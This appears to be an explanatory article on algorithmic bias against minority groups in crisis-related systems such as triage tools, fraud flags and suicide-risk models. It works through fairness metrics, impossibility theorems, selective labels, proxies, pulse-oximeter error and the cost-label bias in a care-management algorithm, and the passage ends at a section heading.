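# Algorithmic bias against minority groups in AI systems used in crises

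## What are crisis-related AI systems, and what does it mean to call one biased?

A crisis-related AI system is an algorithm that ranks, scores or flags people or places in an emergency, or when they depend on emergency or last-resort support. Hospitals use such systems to rank patients by urgency, ambulance services to sort calls, aid agencies to estimate where a storm did the most damage, and welfare offices to flag benefit claims for investigation. Some are machine-learning models, which derive their rules from past records, and others are point systems, which add up points for a few answers on a form.

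Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference between groups in a system's errors or outcomes that the system's purpose does not justify. This section concerns bias against ethnic, racial, religious and other minorities, which the literature on emergencies often treats as established. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Ethical Challenges in AI for Emergency Management*, write that algorithmic recommendations have shown bias against minority groups, and they attribute it to biased training data or flawed design. However, their review set no strict criteria for including studies, and much of the disaster research it cites concerns unequal aid and planning by people, which a model might learn from, rather than the measured errors of a model. Bahamazava (2024), in *Modelling of Economic Implications of Bias in AI-Powered Health Emergency Response Systems*, builds an economic model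 in which each group has a bias factor, which is 1 if the system treats the group correctly and more than 1 if it works against the group. Bias leads to losses of health and welfare in this model, but the model contains no data, and Bahamazava assumed the bias factor. Determining how real systems behave requires measurement, which needs more precise terms than "bias".

### The main kinds of system

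Triage and priority scores rank people. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of guidance on the EU's AI Act, gives examples: software that sorts calls to the European emergency number, 112, by urgency; systems that prioritise patients in emergency departments; and systems that rank applicants for social housing or divide limited home-care hours among eligible people.

Need forecasts apply to places, estimating which districts a flood will reach or which streets a hurricane has wrecked. According to Yuan and colleagues, AI-assisted analysis of satellite and drone images helped direct aid to the hardest-hit areas after Hurricane Harvey in 2017 and Hurricane Ian in 2022.

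Some systems recommend actions to responders during a crisis. One of the European Commission's examples is a program that listens to an emergency call, compares it with earlier calls and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening condition. Another recommends where to send crews to fight a wildfire.

Fraud flags, finally, mark benefit applications or payments that look irregular, so that an official can investigate them.

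Welfare benefits and child protection are also crisis-related. A household on a last-resort benefit has nothing else to fall back on, so stopping its payment creates an emergency. In child protection, a report may concern a child in immediate danger, staff must act on little information, and both a missed case and a wrongful intervention are hard to undo. People cannot choose another provider in either field. The EU's AI Act also puts systems for granting, reducing or reclaiming public benefits under the same point in its list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, as systems for classifying emergency calls, dispatching help and triaging patients. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) reports that the obligations that come with the list will apply to stand-alone systems only from 2 December 2027.

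### One case from data to decision

In one of the European Commission's examples, an authority receives applications for sickness benefit, and an AI system checks them for irregularities and flags some. A case handler then assesses whether each flagged claim is fraudulent. The Commission counts the system as high-risk even though a person makes the decision, because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or suspension. The Commission does not describe how the system works internally, but a typical design would run as follows.

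The authority first gathers data on past applications, such as income, household, address and earlier claims. Some of these variables may be proxies, which are variables that stand in for others. A postcode may be a proxy for ethnicity, for example, so the model's output may still depend on ethnicity even if the data leave it out.

The label, or target, is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Here it might be "an investigator found this claim incorrect". An incorrect claim isn't necessarily fraudulent, since people also make honest mistakes on forms. The authority also knows the outcome only for claims that earlier decision-makers chose to examine, a problem statisticians call selective labels. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in lending, where nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would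 have repaid.

A learning algorithm then searches the records for patterns that connect the data to the label. It produces a model that gives each new application a risk score, a number that estimates how likely an event is. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, the ideal score for a person is the share of people with the same recorded characteristics for whom the event occurs.

To turn scores into flags, the authority must choose a threshold, the score above which it investigates. If a needless investigation does as much harm as a missed fraud, the threshold that minimises total harm is a probability of one half. If needless investigations do more harm, the threshold should be higher. The data cannot show how harmful each error is. In practice, the number of available investigators will often determine the threshold.

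The case handler sees the flag, looks into the claim and decides. The decision enters the records. If the authority later retrains the model on those records, it creates a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions produce the data it is next trained on.

Mitchell and colleagues add that some of the most important choices come earlier, when somebody sets the goal, the population and the available actions. If an authority chooses only between paying applicants and investigating them, it has ruled out ringing them to ask for a missing document, and no statistical test of the model will reveal that omission.

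### Help or suspicion

A biased score can harm a minority by being too high or too low, depending on how the score is used. In the sickness-benefit case, a high score brings suspicion of fraud, so the group's members are harmed when their scores are too high. A high triage score in an emergency department gets a patient seen by a doctor sooner, so the harm comes from scores that are too low. Those scores lead to undertriage, which means rating a patient as less urgent than their condition warrants.

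*Aequitas* (2018), which describes a toolkit for auditing models, recommends choosing which errors to compare based on whether the intervention assists or punishes people. If it assists them, auditors should compare how many people in need the model missed in each group, on the reasoning that unneeded assistance does its recipient no harm. If it punishes them, auditors should compare how many people the model wrongly flagged in each group.

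That may be true of the recipient, but it is less convincing for an emergency service as a whole. An ambulance sent to the wrong address is unavailable to people who need it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that standard evaluations judge each decision separately and assume that a decision about one person doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. That assumption fails when beds or crews are scarce, so wrong flags matter in assistive systems too.

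Child protection fits neither side of the rule well, because a high score may lead to support for a family or to an investigation that ends with the child's removal, and the same visit can start both. Scores that are too low leave children in danger, and those that are too high expose families to intrusion. In the measures that follow, "positive" means only that a person has the outcome in question, such as a heart attack or an incorrect claim.

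### Counting errors in two groups

Take an invented city that applies one model to two groups of 1,000 residents. The base rate, meaning the share of a group that truly has the outcome being predicted, is 20% in group A and 40% in group B. The model finds 75% of the true cases in each group, and 60% of its flags are right in each. A confusion matrix, which sets the model's flags against the truth, looks like this:

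| | A: flagged | A: not flagged | B: flagged | B: not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the outcome | 150 | 50 | 300 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 100 | 700 | 200 | 400 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 500 | 500 |

All the usual measures come from dividing one cell by a total.

| Measure | Meaning | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of the whole group that the model flags | 25% | 50% |
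| True positive rate | Among people with the outcome, the share flagged | 75% | 75% |
| False negative rate | Among people with the outcome, the share missed | 25% | 25% |
| False positive rate | Among people without the outcome, the share wrongly flagged | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Among people flagged, the share flagged rightly | 60% | 60% |
| False discovery rate | Among people flagged, the share flagged wrongly | 40% | 40% |

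The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to mix up because both are based on the same wrongly flagged people, 100 in group A and 200 in group B. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, which is 40% in both groups. This is the rate that matters to an official opening a flagged file. An honest resident cares more about the false positive rate, the share of all honest people who are wrongly flagged, which is one in eight in group A and one in three in group B.

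Whether the model is fair depends on which of several criteria one applies. Equal selection rates, also known as demographic or statistical parity, require the model to flag the same share of each group, which this model does not do. But this criterion has a weakness, which *Classification* illustrates with a company that hires at the same rate from two groups but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. Similarly, an aid agency could help a quarter of each group while choosing well in one and almost at random in the other. And if group B really has twice the need, helping equal shares of both groups leaves more of that need unmet.

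Error rate balance requires both false positive rates and false negative rates to be equal across groups. The model meets one of these two conditions. It also satisfies predictive parity, which requires equal positive predictive values (PPVs) across groups.

A model is calibrated if a given score means the same actual risk in every group. A model can have predictive parity without being calibrated. In the example, a flag means a 60% risk in both groups, but the absence of a flag means a risk of 6.7% in group A (50 of 750) and 20% in group B (100 of 500). Conversely, Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score may fail predictive parity at a given threshold, because the two groups' scores can be spread differently above it.

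### Why the measures conflict

The gap in false positive rates is a matter of arithmetic. Write p for the base rate and N for the size of a group. The model rightly flags (true positive rate × p × N) people and wrongly flags (false positive rate × (1 − p) × N). Among all flags, the ratio of wrong to right ones is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Dividing the second count by the first, setting the result equal to that ratio and rearranging gives

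false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × true positive rate.

For group A this is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.75, or 12.5%. For group B it is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.75, or 33.3%. The groups differ only in the first factor, which depends solely on the base rate.

Chouldechova used this identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news outlet ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, answered that the score had predictive parity. Both claims were correct, and they were compatible because the groups had different base rates. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ, a score with equal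 PPVs at a given threshold cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates at that threshold. One of the two error rates can still be equal, as the false negative rate is in the invented city. The conflict disappears if a model never flags anyone wrongly, because PPV is then 1 and the right-hand side of the identity is zero for every group.

Equalising false positive rates can make a model miss more true cases. Suppose the city wants a false positive rate of 12.5% in group B as well, and still wants 60% of flags to be right. By the identity, the true positive rate in group B must fall from 75% to about 28%, so the model would find about 113 of the group's 400 true cases instead of 300. If the model is a triage tool, it would miss another 187 patients. The city could instead seek a model with identical error rates in both groups, but then 80% of flags would be right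 in group B and 60% in group A, and an official would have reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the person's group. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculated that equalising false positive rates at equal PPVs would raise the share of Black reoffenders the tool misses to around 70%, and suggested that unequal PPVs may sometimes be the better choice.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that does not involve a threshold. It has three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and people who do not have the outcome also receive the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates.

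The invented city's numbers can be used to work through the proof. If a score is calibrated, the scores in each group add up to the group's number of true cases, which is 200 in group A and 400 in group B. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so 800x + 200y = 200 for group A and 600x + 400y = 400 for group B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions.

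Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can approximately meet all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The same limit applies to a triage nurse or a panel of caseworkers who estimate risk, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer human judgement to a model. Aiming for equal selection rates does not remove the conflict either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) recounts later work showing that any two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration conflict when base rates differ, with some technical exceptions.

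The conflict between fairness criteria can sometimes be partly avoided. Reich and Vijaykumar, whose work *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* surveys, showed that a calibrated score can lead to decisions with equal error rates, because calibration then applies to the score and equal error rates to the decision made after the threshold. This works only if the person making the decision applies the threshold mechanically. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) finds that equal error rates and predictive parity can hold together when the decision rule changes people's behaviour. That might apply to deliberate benefit fraud, but it is hard to see how it would help with strokes or floods, which happen regardless of a dispatcher's threshold.

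Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give a result on the size of the conflict that is more useful in practice. It applies to scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole and covers two kinds of unfairness: differences in average score between groups among people with the same outcome, and miscalibration within groups. With suitable weights, the two always add up to the model's mean squared error multiplied by a gap in group shares. In the invented city, group B accounts for 67% of people with the outcome and 43% of people without it, so the gap is 0.24. The designer cannot change that gap but can reduce the total by making the model more accurate. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged only moves unfairness from one kind to the other. However, a disadvantage in one place can cancel an advantage elsewhere in the sum, so a small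 total does not guarantee that each part is small.

### When is a disparity a bias?

A disparity is any difference between groups in a measure. It becomes a bias when the system's purpose does not justify it. The theorems show that some disparity is unavoidable when base rates differ, but not which disparity is justified. People have to decide which one to accept, as officials in Amsterdam did for a model that screened welfare applications.

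Scholars disagree about which measure of fairness to use, and *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* sets out the main positions. Hedden argues that only calibration bears on fairness, because even the best possible predictions, uninfluenced by group membership, can produce unequal error rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel object to error rates for a different reason. Adding many obviously high-risk people to a group can change its false positive rate even if the rule for borderline cases stays the same. Srebro, by contrast, holds that unequal error rates make the disadvantaged group bear the consequences of the model's uncertainty. Hellman considers calibration a standard for beliefs, whereas fairness concerns actions. She proposes comparing the groups' ratios of false positives to false negatives, because the ratio shows how a decision-maker weighs the two mistakes. In the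 invented city that ratio is 2 in both groups, so the model looks even-handed by Hellman's measure, although honest members of group B are far more likely to come under suspicion.

The stakes should probably matter more here than any general ranking of the measures. In a triage system, a false positive rate of 33% means extra examinations for group B, which somewhat disadvantages other patients. In a fraud system, the same rate means that one in three honest claimants is investigated. The authority would have to show why a better model, a higher threshold or gentler checks could not serve its purpose.

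None of these measures can identify the cause of a disparity. *Classification* describes two situations that can produce identical statistics. A decision-maker may act on group membership out of spite, or the decision may reflect an inequality that arose elsewhere in society. A counterfactual audit can investigate further by changing only a person's stated identity or circumstances and checking whether the output changes. This test also has limits, since a model can still respond to a postcode after the auditor has changed the stated ethnicity.

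A system that uses accurate data may still be biased. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish statistical bias, a mismatch between the data and the world, from societal bias, in which the data accurately record an objectionable situation. If damp housing causes more asthma in a minority group, a triage model should use that fact to send help, but an insurer or welfare office that used it to withhold coverage or benefits would add to the original wrong.

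Measured base rates may also be wrong. Chouldechova raises this problem about the COMPAS analysis. According to FBI statistics, police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as law-abiding had reoffended, and the comparison misleads if police catch one group more often than the other. In the invented city, suppose that 40% of both groups filed incorrect claims, but investigators uncovered all of them in group B and only half in group A. The records would show base rates of 40% for group B and 20% for group A. An auditor who trusted them would count some correct flags in group A as mistakes, and would think the remaining disparity was mathematically unavoidable, although it isn't when the true base rates are equal.

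## How do training data put minority groups at a disadvantage?

Training data can put a minority at a disadvantage in four ways. They may contain too few cases from the group, measure its members' condition less accurately, show outcomes only for people whom officials chose to examine, or hold far more information about people who depend on public services than about everyone else. More data would solve only some of these problems, so an auditor has to work out which are present.

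### Too few cases from a group

A learning algorithm usually selects the model with the smallest total error across all its training records. A group that makes up 2% of the records barely affects that total, so if a warning sign means something different in that group, the algorithm will still weight the sign to suit the majority. Many methods also discard variables that add little overall accuracy, even if they matter a great deal for a small group.

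Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) describes research by Yates Coley and colleagues on how well suicide-risk models work for different groups. They used the records of nearly 14 million outpatient mental health visits in seven US health systems to build two models, a standard regression and a machine-learning random forest, that estimate the risk of suicide within 90 days of a visit. They trained the models on half of the patients and tested them on the other half. The 5% of visits that one model rated riskiest included nearly half of the suicides among white patients, but only about 7% of those among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

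| Group | Visits in the test half | Visits followed by suicide (both halves) | Rate per 10,000 visits | Accuracy of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4,031,135 | 2,134 | 2.65 | High |
| Hispanic | 1,664,166 | 392 | 1.18 | High |
| Asian | 313,011 | 187 | 2.99 | High |
| Race not recorded | 274,702 | 313 | 5.71 | Poor |
| Black | 578,508 | 65 | 0.56 | Poor |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 48,025 | 21 | 2.18 | Poor |

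The number of cases seems to matter more than the number of records. Black patients made more visits than Asian patients, but only a third as many of their visits preceded a suicide. With half the patients set aside for testing, the algorithms could learn from perhaps 30 such visits by Black patients and about ten by American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

But a scarcity of cases cannot fully explain the problem. Patients with no recorded race supplied more cases than Asian patients did, and the models still performed poorly for them. The usual measure of accuracy here is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The regression model's AUC was 0.83 among white patients, 0.64 among patients with no recorded race and 0.60 among American Indian and Alaska Native patients.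 More records of the same kind would not correct the other possible causes that Kaiser Permanente lists: Black and Native patients have less access to mental health care, clinicians are less likely to diagnose their conditions, and officials may record some of their suicides as accidents.

Differences in base rates probably also explain part of the gap. Suicide followed Black patients' visits about a fifth as often as white patients' visits, so even a calibrated model would tend to place fewer of Black patients' visits in the top 5% and identify a smaller share of their suicides. Base rates do not explain the result for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, whose recorded rate was close to that of white patients.

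Too few cases in the training data can make a group's scores too high or too low. Coley's models missed a larger share of suicides among Black and Native patients than among white patients, so a clinic that relied on them would have offered these patients less help. However, the health systems were using different models.

Later studies suggest that more cases do help. Suicide attempts are far more common than deaths, and models that predict attempts tend to show smaller gaps. Healio's *Model performs well in predicting suicide attempts across races, ethnicities* (2023) reports that Santiago Papini and colleagues tested a model on 1.4 million visits in Northern California, 9,093 of which preceded an attempt. The AUC was 0.85 and varied little between groups. But at a threshold with a false positive rate of 5%, the true positive rate ranged from 28% for American Indian and Alaska Native patients,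 who had the highest rate of attempts, to 48% for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. Groups with similar AUCs can therefore have different true positive rates at the threshold clinicians use. *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* describes a model for teenagers whose data included 200 Black adolescents who had attempted suicide. Its AUC was 0.79 for Black and 0.82 for white adolescents, a difference that could be due to chance. Kaiser Permanente also says that an audit of the attempt model it uses in Washington State found no racial or ethnic disparities in performance.

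Some models work even for a group that their developers barely sampled. In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) tested two published models at an Indian Health Service facility in the southwestern United States, where 94% of the patients they analysed were American Indian or Alaska Native. One model, from the Mental Health Research Network, was originally validated on a sample in which only 1.1% of visits were by such patients. It predicted suicide attempts with an AUC of 0.81, although its scores did not match the actual risks until the team recalibrated them.

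Training on the group's own records brought only a small gain at that facility. Goklish, Haroz and colleagues report in *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* that a model built from local data reached 0.83. That model is still worth having, because it found 43% of the emergency visits followed by a suicide attempt or death when it flagged the top 5% of scores, while the alternative, a short questionnaire, found 18%.

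Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025), in *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, found a similar result for a different kind of minority, veterans with recent involvement in the criminal legal system. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses REACH VET to flag the 0.1% of its patients at highest risk of suicide each month. After being retrained only on veterans from this minority, the model missed 52.7% of the group's suicides and attempts, down from 55.1%, but the change was not statistically significant.

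Auditors normally look for this problem by measuring accuracy separately for each group, but a shortage of cases also makes those measurements less reliable. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, one test set contained only one Black patient with a suicide attempt, so the true positive rate for Black patients could only be 0% or 100%. Even in Coley's very large dataset, when the top 10% of visits were flagged, the regression model's true positive rate for Black patients was 10%, with a confidence interval from 0% to 23%. An audit should therefore report the number of cases behind each figure, and may have to pool data from several years or hospitals to reach a conclusion.

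### Inputs that measure one group less accurately

A triage model may have plenty of cases from every group and still rely on faulty readings. The best-studied example is the pulse oximeter, a clip that shines two beams of light through a finger and estimates blood oxygen from how much of each beam the tissue absorbs. Skin pigment also absorbs light, which causes errors in the estimate. *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups* traces reports of this problem back to 1990.

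Researchers check oximeters against a laboratory test of arterial blood. They look for occult hypoxaemia, in which the oximeter shows an acceptable saturation of 92–96% but the true figure is below 88%. Among readings in that range at the University of Michigan Hospital in 2020, 11.7% of those from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients were cases of occult hypoxaemia. In older data from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

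The error mattered more during the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals used oxygen thresholds to decide who should receive treatment. Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry*, studied patients at five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins system. Compared with readings for white patients, the oximeter overestimated saturation by an average of 1.2 percentage points in Black patients, 1.1 in Hispanic patients and 1.7 in Asian patients. Patients became eligible for treatment at a reading of 94% or less, so an overestimate of one point excluded someone whose true saturation was 94%.

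The team then used a statistical model to estimate true saturation in a separate set of patients, and identified 1,903 who had probably become eligible before the oximeter showed it. Staff recognised eligibility at a rate 29% lower for Black patients than white patients, and 23% lower for Hispanic patients. They never recognised it in 451 patients, more than half of whom were Black. When staff eventually recognised eligibility, Black patients had waited a median of one hour longer than white patients.

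These delays were calculated from estimated oxygen saturation. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (Fawzy, Wu et al., 2023) repeated the work with measured values from a network of 186 hospitals. The odds that the oximeter would conceal a need for treatment were 46% higher for Black patients and 18% higher for Hispanic patients than for white patients. Patients with a concealed need received COVID-19 drugs after a median of 7.3 hours, compared with 6.5 hours for the rest, and had 2.4 times the odds of returning to hospital within 30 days. These consequences did not differ significantly by race, so minority patients were worse off because they were more likely to have a misleading reading.

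The evidence on deaths is mixed. Fawzy and colleagues found no significant difference in mortality, but *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* includes a study of 26,603 intensive care patients that linked occult hypoxaemia to higher mortality.

None of these studies tested an AI system, but a triage model that uses oximeter readings would inherit the error. The error makes patients look healthier than they are, so the model would probably undertriage them. More data from the same devices would not help, since each new record would contain the same error. Subtracting a point or two from Black patients' readings would correct the average error but not its greater variability, so the full remedy is a better device. In one large set of surgical patients in the review, the standard deviation of the error was 9.1 percentage points for Black patients and 6.3 for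 white patients.

To detect the problem, an auditor has to compare the input with a more reliable measurement in each group. Checking the model's predictions against its labels may not be enough. If a hospital defines "needed treatment" as an oximeter reading of 94% or less, the same error affects both the input and the label, and the model will appear accurate in every group.

In early responses, the US Food and Drug Administration warned that oximeters may be less accurate in people with dark skin, while the UK's medicines regulator said it knew of no incidents in which skin colour had adversely affected the use of oximeters in care. The UK statement offers limited reassurance. *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups* notes that individual cases are hard to identify because so many factors influence a patient's treatment.

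### Outcomes that depend on whom officials examine

Oximeter research also has a problem with selective labels. Researchers know a patient's true oxygen saturation only if a doctor ordered an arterial blood test, and only 1,216 of the 7,126 COVID-19 patients in the Johns Hopkins study had an oximeter reading and a blood test at about the same time. Fawzy and colleagues acknowledge that their later study leaves out people whose oximeter overestimated their saturation and who never had the blood test. Those patients may have had worse outcomes than anyone in the data.

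A hypothetical example shows what a model learns from such records. A benefits office has 1,000 claims from each of two groups, A and B, and 10% of each group's claims are incorrect. Investigators check 100 randomly chosen claims from group A and 200 claims from group B that neighbours have reported. The neighbours are often right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims in reality | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
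| Incorrect claims among those investigated | 10 of 100 (10%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Apparent rate if the office counts uninvestigated claims as correct | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |

If the office does not record which claims neighbours reported, a model trained only on the investigated claims will associate group B with three times group A's risk, and will give a high score to next year's claimants from group B even if nobody has reported them. If the office instead trains the model on all 2,000 claims and counts the uninvestigated ones as correct, group B's apparent risk is six times group A's. In fact, only 40 of the 800 uninvestigated claims from group B are incorrect (5%), compared with 90 of 900 from group A (10%).

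The bias would reverse if investigators opened files in group B on the slightest suspicion but waited for strong evidence in group A. They would find errors in a smaller share of the files they opened in group B, and a model trained on the opened files would underestimate that group's risk. In a fraud system, this would spare group B some investigations. In medicine, where doctors may order tests more readily for one group than for another, it could lead to undertriage of the group tested more readily.

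Gathering more records in the same way would only make the wrong estimate more precise. The office needs to check a random sample of claims from both groups, including claims with low scores. These checks take staff time and put some honest people through an inspection. They are even harder in medicine, where they may involve an invasive test.

A random sample of claims is also the best way to audit the model. The usual test, which uses records held back from training, would miss the problem because those records cover only investigated claims. The model predicts that 30% of group B's claims are incorrect, and about 30% of group B's held-back claims are incorrect, so the model looks well calibrated. An auditor without a random sample can at least ask why each claim was investigated.

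### Unequal presence in administrative records

Official databases hold many more records on some people than on others. Suppose two parents have equally severe depression. One attends a public clinic and receives housing support, so the county has a record of each appointment. The other pays a private therapist, whose notes the county never sees. A model that counts recorded contacts will give the parent at the public clinic a higher score. That score leads to suspicion in child protection but to help in a queue for supportive housing. A parent who avoids services out of fear, or can't use them because there is no interpreter, gets a low score in both systems.

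Haroz and colleagues offer some evidence that counts of records can mislead. They also tested a model from Vanderbilt University, which relied more heavily than the Mental Health Research Network's model on counts of administrative codes for diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions. Its AUC for suicide attempts was 0.68, compared with 0.81 for the other model. The visits it scored in the top tenth included 20% of those that preceded an attempt, compared with 51% for the other model. Prescriptions for a common type of antidepressant were the seventh most important variable when Vanderbilt developed the model, but ranked 825th among the patients at the Indian Health Service facility. Haroz and colleagues suspect that such counts partly reflect how local clinicians and health systems work. This is a hypothesis, because the two models also used different algorithms and were trained on different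 patients.

A model that scores visits cannot flag people who have no recent visits on record. At the same facility, 28% of suicide attempts and half of the 36 suicide deaths occurred without a suitable visit in the preceding 90 days. Disaster Recovery Journal's *Why Emergency Management's AI Adoption Needs Equity Auditing Requirements*, an opinion article by a paramedic, raises the same concern about emergency registries that omit housebound patients or people who do not speak English. It does not measure how often this happens.

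Frequent contact with services can raise a group's risk scores, but high scores are not necessarily wrong. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) found that veterans with recent legal involvement made up 0.8% of VA patients but 11.8% of those flagged by its suicide-risk model. The model uses health care use as an input, and the study identified these veterans through their contact with VA justice programmes, so extensive records may have contributed to their overrepresentation. But they died by suicide or attempted it at ten times the rate of VA patients as a whole. Among flagged patients, 6.8% of the legally involved had one of these outcomes within 30 days, compared with 5.2% overall, so by this measure the model did not exaggerate their risk.

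More years of data from the same agencies would widen the gap between people with long files and people with none. Adding records from private providers would narrow it but reduce privacy. A designer could also replace counts of agency contacts with variables that mean much the same for everyone, such as a previous suicide attempt.

An auditor could compare the scores of people who have the same need, according to a survey or another independent source, but different amounts of recorded contact. An auditor could also use a test from Haroz and colleagues, who shuffled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. If shuffling a count of appointments reduces accuracy for one group but not another, the count is probably measuring something different in each.

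### Why deleting race does not remove the problem

The VA has tried removing race from REACH VET, its algorithm for flagging patients at risk of suicide. According to The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), the original version treated being a man, especially a white man, as a sign of higher risk. Officials defended this by saying that it predicted suicide. Because the model flags a fixed share of patients, raising some people's scores pushes others off the list. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the revised version, REACH VET 2.0, no longer uses race or ethnicity, so two patients whose records differ only in those respects should now receive the same score.

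Their records are rarely identical, though, and the remaining variables can act as proxies. REACH VET had no variable for legal involvement, yet it flagged legally involved veterans about 15 times as often as expected from their share of patients. When Meerwijk and colleagues added such a variable, the model's predictive ability did not change, presumably because its other variables already carried the relevant information. Language or type of insurance could carry information about ethnicity in the same way.

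Deleting group membership from the data also leaves the errors in the records. Suppose that the invented benefits office does this but keeps each claimant's district, and that 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in the north. If the investigated claims are split between districts in the same proportions, 50 of the 180 in the north were incorrect (28%), as were 20 of the 120 in the south (17%). A model that uses only the district would give group B an average score of 26% and group A an average of 19%, although the true rate of incorrect claims is 10% for both. The gap is still there, though narrower than the original 30% against 10%, and members of group A who live in the north now receive the same inflated score as members of group B who live there.

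Deleting race from the data sometimes prevents a useful correction. An oximeter reading of 95% in a Black patient corresponds on average to roughly 94% in a white patient. A model could learn this difference from data on race and accurate outcomes, but without race it would have to treat a 95% reading the same way in both patients. Skin tone would be a better variable than race for this purpose, but hospitals would have to measure it.

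Keeping race as an input also carries a risk. In Coley's data, the recorded suicide rate after visits by Black patients was about a fifth of the rate for white patients, so a model that used race would probably lower Black patients' scores. If officials had misclassified some Black patients' suicides as accidents, the model would underestimate Black patients' risk, and they could be offered less help as a result. Whether to include race therefore depends on whether the recorded outcomes are accurate for each group.

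An agency that removes race from a model's inputs still needs to keep race data for audits, because comparing error rates between groups requires knowing who belongs to each group. The VA declined to give reporters data on the veterans whom the original REACH VET had flagged, so outsiders could not make that comparison. For REACH VET 2.0, a counterfactual audit that changed only a patient's recorded race could not replace the comparison, because race is no longer an input.

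## How can a model's design create bias when its data are accurate?

Even when records are accurate, the choice of what a model predicts, how a formula turns records into a score or a payment, or where the threshold lies can put a group at a disadvantage. Three US systems, only one of them a learned model, illustrate the problem.

| System | Type | What its users wanted to know | What it measured instead | Applied in practice? |
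|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care-management algorithm | Learned model | Who needs extra care | Next year's medical costs | Yes |
| COVID-19 relief for hospitals | Fixed formula | How much support each hospital needs | Past revenue | Yes, in 2020 |
| Ventilator rationing plans | Point score with thresholds | Who is likely to survive if treated | Current organ failure | Not by spring 2021 |

### A care-management algorithm that predicted cost

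Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments, which help prevent emergencies. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm of this kind. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

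The full study, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, used records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm calculated a risk score from each patient's insurance claims for the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

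Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia. According to earlier research that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, the difference in the diabetes marker alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

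The team then simulated what would happen if this gap closed. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no model can know in advance, so a real model would probably produce a smaller increase.

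The bias came from the label the developer trained the algorithm to predict, which was a patient's total medical costs in the coming year. The algorithm predicted these costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the costs were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only whether the score was calibrated for cost would have found almost nothing wrong.

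### Why accurate cost predictions misjudge illness

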